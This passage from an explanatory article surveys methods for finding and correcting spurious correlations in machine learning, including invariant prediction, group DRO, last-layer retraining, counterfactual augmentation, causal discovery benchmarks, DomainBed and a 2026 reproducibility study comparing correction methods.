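Within either hospital, the model with both features has the smallest error, so it would score best on held-out patients from that hospital. But if hospital B used the version fitted to hospital A's data, the error variance would be 6.5, worse than the 5 from predicting average damage for everyone.

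*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this kind of comparison to search for causes. Its method fits a model for every subset of the features, discards each subset whose coefficients or errors differ between environments (the sets of conditions under which data were collected), and reports the features that all the remaining subsets share. Here only exposure remains, so the method reports it as a cause of damage.

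With a 5% test, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported feature is a true cause. The method achieves this by leaving out features that the data do not clearly identify as causes. If exposure had varied equally at both hospitals, damage would have had the same distribution at both, so the empty subset would also have survived and the method would have reported nothing. It also reports nothing when all the data come from one environment. The basic version assumes that no hidden confounder affects the target and that the environments do not change how the target responds to its causes. For example, if hospital B read its scans differently, the test might reject exposure.

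The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features already give over a million. The method also needs a list of meaningful features, which a photograph does not provide. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced along with the coloured digits, lets a neural network learn the features instead. It looks for features from which a single final classifier is the best one in every environment. In practice, training minimises the sum over environments of

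error + λ × (slope of the error)²

The slope measures how quickly the error in that environment would change if the model's outputs were scaled up or down. It is zero when the outputs have the best scale. λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the exposure-only model's outputs have the best scale at both hospitals. The outputs of the two-feature model from hospital A would have to be multiplied by −1 at hospital B, so its penalty would be large.

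According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee for invariant risk minimization covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments. Developers also have to record which environment each case came from, but they usually shuffle all their data together, which destroys that information.

### Balancing the groups

Other methods start with a suspected spurious feature and divide the data into groups by label and that feature, such as waterbirds on land. If two rare groups each make up 1% of the photos, a model that misclassifies only those photos has an average error of 2%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) therefore minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. During training, it gives each group a weight that grows while the group's error is high.

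Sagawa and colleagues found that prioritising the worst-performing group during training fails with large networks that can memorise their training data, because the training error approaches zero in every group, leaving none to prioritise. When they stopped training early or penalised large weights more strongly, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

Group DRO can also use whole environments as its groups, but this is less powerful. *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that minimising the worst environment's error amounts to reweighting the environments. Colour still predicts the label in any mixture of the two training sets of coloured digits, so a model can still rely on it. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of colour and label removes the correlation.

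Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, is simpler. A developer trains a network normally, collects a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group, and retrains only the final layer on it. The method assumes that the earlier layers already detect the right features and the final layer just gives the shortcut too much weight.

Counterfactual augmentation instead adds edited copies of existing cases to the data. Each copy changes the suspect feature but keeps the correct label, such as a picture of a cow moved from grass to sand. This assumes that the edit changes nothing relevant to the label. Lee and colleagues note that this and other methods have removed shortcuts from models that judge whether one sentence implies another, but only after people had found the shortcuts by experimenting.

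### Causal discovery and an artefact of simulation

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the whole causal diagram of a dataset. Some test which variables become independent once others are held fixed. These algorithms generally require that no common causes are hidden and no effects exactly cancel, and even then they cannot distinguish Markov equivalent diagrams, which imply the same independences. Other algorithms search for the diagram that best fits the data. NOTEARS, from 2018, models each variable as a weighted sum of the others, minimises the total squared error and forbids loops.

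NOTEARS and a similar algorithm, GOLEM, were very accurate at recovering causal diagrams from simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced this accuracy to an unintended feature of the simulations. Each variable was a weighted sum of its causes plus its own random noise, so variance tended to increase from cause to effect. In a chain of three variables with weights of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1, the variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order. In typical simulations, the variable at the end of a causal path had a higher variance than the one at the start over 94% of the time.

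A simple baseline that sorts the variables by increasing variance and predicts each one from those before it matched the algorithms NOTEARS and GOLEM. Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1 should not matter, since measuring a weight in grams instead of kilograms does not change what causes what. But after rescaling, the baseline did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS became far less accurate. In a real dataset on protein signalling, variance increased along only 57% of the causal paths, close to the 50% expected by chance, and no algorithm was consistently ahead.

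Rescaling does not completely fix the benchmark, because it leaves correlations unchanged. In the chain above, the correlation rises from 0.83 between the first two variables to 0.94 between the last two. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing the causal direction from such a rise beats chance in simulated chains. A good score on simulated data is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can find causes in real data.

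### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. Suppose vaccinated people die less often than unvaccinated people during flu season. An epidemiologist can repeat the analysis for deaths in summer, when there is almost no flu for the vaccine to prevent. If vaccinated people also die less often then, they were probably healthier to begin with, which would explain at least part of the winter difference.

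Developers can black out the lungs in a set of X-rays and train a network on what remains. If the network can still predict pneumonia, the images probably contain a shortcut.

A negative control can reveal bias, but correcting the bias takes further assumptions. The control can also miss bias if the confounder behind it affects only the main comparison. Summer deaths, for example, would reflect a difference in general health, but not a difference in how often people meet flu patients at work. Finding no bias with the control therefore does not prove that the main comparison is unbiased.

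### DomainBed: ordinary training under fair tuning

By 2020, researchers had published many methods for making image classifiers work in new conditions, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare nine training methods on seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, trained 45,900 networks in total, each on all the domains in a dataset but one, and tested them on the one left out.

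Each method has settings, such as λ, and the choice of settings mattered a great deal. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Method | Seven datasets, tuned on training domains | Coloured digits, tuned on training domains | Coloured digits, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
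| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL (best average) | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

CORAL trains a network to produce features with similar averages and correlations in every domain. No method, including CORAL, beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Invariant risk minimisation did far better on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test domain, which are usually unavailable in real use. Tuning on images from the training domains tends to favour settings that let the network use colour, because colour is predictive there.

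Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected this was mainly because they had used a larger network, tuned it carefully and trained it on randomly altered copies of the images. They did not rule out that the same changes could improve the specialised methods.

DomainBed only partly tests methods for removing spurious correlations because, apart from the coloured digits, its datasets mostly change the style of the images rather than the link between a shortcut and the label. Later methods also need to be compared with ordinary training. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) reports beating group DRO by 10.1 points on DomainNet, but ordinary training had already beaten group DRO by 7.5 points on that dataset in DomainBed.

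### Correcting a model with eight counterexamples

A study from April 2026 tested correction methods on strong shortcuts with very little data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used five sets of images:

- artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the background is the shortcut
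- celebrity faces, smiling or not, with a watermark whose strength is the shortcut
- celebrity faces, blond or not, with gender as the shortcut
- tissue slides with or without breast cancer, with the hospital's colour tint as the shortcut
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the shortcut

The researchers made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In one, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images, and in the other, only one of the two classes was unbalanced. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings, so each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle dataset was too small to resample, so they used it unchanged, with at least 93 training images in each group.

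For each of the nine versions, they first trained a network normally and then tried to correct it with five methods. Three were group DRO, last-layer retraining and a form of counterfactual augmentation. The other two find a direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. P-ClArC removes the component along that direction from every image's representation, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. Both assume that the shortcut corresponds to one direction and that the relevant features do not share it.

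The augmentation method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), has four steps:

1. A generative model alters each image slightly until the network changes its answer.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the correct label has really changed.
3. If it has not, the network probably responded to a shortcut. The altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The final layer is retrained on the enlarged dataset.

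The table averages the published results over the nine versions. Average accuracy gives all four groups equal weight.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Versions with higher average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 9 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 9 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 8 of 9 |
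| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 8 of 9 |

The improvement varied a lot. On the artificial squares with a 98% match, CFKD raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%, while last-layer retraining reached only 52.1%. When gender was the shortcut for blond hair, CFKD gained 6 and 11 points on the two versions, and no other method gained more than 2.4. But on one version of the tissue slides, CFKD made no difference to average accuracy, and last-layer retraining came first with a gain of 6.4 points. The researchers could not find out why CFKD failed there. They could not tell whether the altered slides were realistic, because that takes expert knowledge of tissue.

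The ranking is less certain than it appears from the averages. Bender helped invent CFKD. The teacher in the experiments was another network, trained on data with groups of equal size, so CFKD used information about the rare groups that the other methods lacked. A human teacher could supply similar knowledge, but would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000.

Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend using images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data. This usually left 32 images, which the network had already memorised, so it made almost no errors on them and there was little to correct. On the follicles, with 372 images, the method came second. The researchers also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use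 it from the start of training.

The settings were also hard to choose, because with two validation images in a rare group, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings, so some combinations will do well on those two images by luck. The follicles had larger validation groups, but P-ClArC's selected model still scored 76.6% on the test, while a version that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%.

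### What someone has to supply

Every method in this section relies on information that is not in the pooled data, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

| Method | What someone must supply |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction, invariant risk minimisation | The environment each case came from |
| Group DRO | The suspect feature's value for every training case |
| Last-layer retraining | The same for a small balanced set |
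| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Examples with and without the suspect feature |
| Counterfactual augmentation | Features to change, or a judge of altered cases |
| Causal discovery | Assumptions about hidden causes and noise |
| Negative controls | A comparison whose true effect is zero |

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call it a strong assumption that group information is available, and they survey several attempts to do without it. Some methods infer the environments from the data. Others train a first model and treat the cases it gets wrong as the rare groups. This second approach can work if the first model uses the shortcut and has not memorised the exceptions. Seven of Delzer and Bender's nine uncorrected networks classified every training image correctly, so they left no errors from which to identify the rare groups.

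Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, a program that makes a saliency map for each image and clusters similar maps. It worked well only on the artificial squares. Among the faces with watermarks, it put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. On the tissue slides, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images, and for hair colour it sorted some faces by background. The bar and the backgrounds may have been real shortcuts, but they were not the ones the researchers were trying to remove. For four of the nine versions, the researchers could not get usable labels even when they drew the clusters by hand.

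Poor labels can make a correction harmful. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered average accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%. CFKD does not need group labels, but its teacher must still identify which changes matter.

### Larger and more varied data

One proposal is to train on larger and more varied data, which would make shortcuts unreliable without anyone having to identify them. DomainBed gives this some support. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe randomly altering training images as a way to remove features. For example, a network trained on many pictures in both colour and grey is less likely to rely on colour. The pneumonia networks trained on X-rays from two hospitals also did better at a third hospital than those trained on X-rays from one.

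Similarly, the language model RoBERTa learned from about ten times as much text as BERT and relied on fewer of the shortcuts that UNMASK tested. But its developers also changed the training procedure, so the extra text may not explain the whole difference.

The example with the two hospitals shows that more data would help only if they broke the spurious correlation, which fits what Stojnić and colleagues found with web photos. If 90% of the pooled records come from hospital A, ordinary regression gives dose a coefficient of 0.26, and adding more records in the same proportions would not change that. If half come from each hospital, the two opposite correlations cancel and the coefficient is zero. Ordinary training then finds the same model as the invariance test, without being told which hospital each record came from.

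Fokoué argues that no amount of data or model capacity can replace causal assumptions. His central theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible environment, but a model is used in only some of those environments. The proof also treats any feature whose link to the label never changes as causal. This leaves out stable but non-causal patterns, such as the link between the tide and the brightness of the night.

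Neither of the two large comparisons settles the question. Delzer and Bender trained small networks from scratch on about a thousand images, so their results may not apply to a model already trained on billions of images. DomainBed did not vary the amount of training data. A direct test would be to plant the same shortcut in the data used to fine-tune a large model, then compare the correction methods with spending the same money on more varied examples.

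Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who needs a program to recognise cartoons could label a small set of cartoons instead of relying on a network trained on photographs. But this requires knowing in advance that the program will have to deal with cartoons.
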